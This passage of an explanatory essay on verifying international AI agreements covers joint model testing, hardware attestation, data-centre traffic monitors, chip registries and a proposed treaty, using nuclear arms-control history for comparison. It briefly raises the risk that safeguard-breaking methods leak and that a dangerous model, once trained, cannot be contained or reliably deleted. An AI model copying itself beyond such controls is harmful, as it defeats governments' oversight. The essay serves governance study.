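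Countries could begin by testing AI models together and later move to checking hardware, without involving the chip plants. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends beginning with an exchange of methods and joint evaluations, and gradually exploring whether countries could accept each other's results. To check commitments, it suggests reviewing records, testing how models behave and exploring "hardware attestation", in which a chip provides signed evidence about itself or the software it is running. Experts from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu contributed, as did several from Western universities, though the report does not represent their institutions' views.

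Testing could be the more sensitive subject, however, because sharing a method of breaking a model's safeguards reveals much more than sharing a serial number. Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, including a study by Ding of American help with nuclear safety in Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

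Data centres are another candidate, because developers train and run models there. The working draft on data centres proposes much more than the exchange of locations that Scher and colleagues suggest. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic, and the other government would receive only codes, like those suggested for the register. That government could later demand that a random sample of the recorded traffic go into a secure room, where computers would check it and report only an agreed answer. The goal is equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, at less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. This is still a design, and the draft includes an invitation for experts to find its flaws.

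Monitors in a data centre could learn what the chips there were doing, but not how many other data centres existed. Counting the chips made at fabs would help, because the total should equal the number in declared data centres plus those exported or scrapped. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar system for tracking individual chips, first with a unique number for each chip and a registry, then with records of every transfer and random audits. According to the paper, the full system would probably take years or decades, as the nuclear one did.

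Scher and colleagues would prefer a treaty with full monitoring, and they describe their staged path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips together outside a monitored site, and inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips. Barnett argues that governments should hurry because they can prevent a dangerous model from being trained much more easily than they can contain one. Training takes many thousands of chips, but a few can run the finished model, and no government could prove that it had deleted every copy. A sequence that reached inspections in 2032 might therefore come too late to prevent the training of such a model.

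Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. While American companies are ahead, Beijing could easily see a halt to AI development the same way. A serious AI accident might change minds in both capitals. Officials would then want a way to count chips within weeks, and they would have one if a committee had already tested a register at two fabs.
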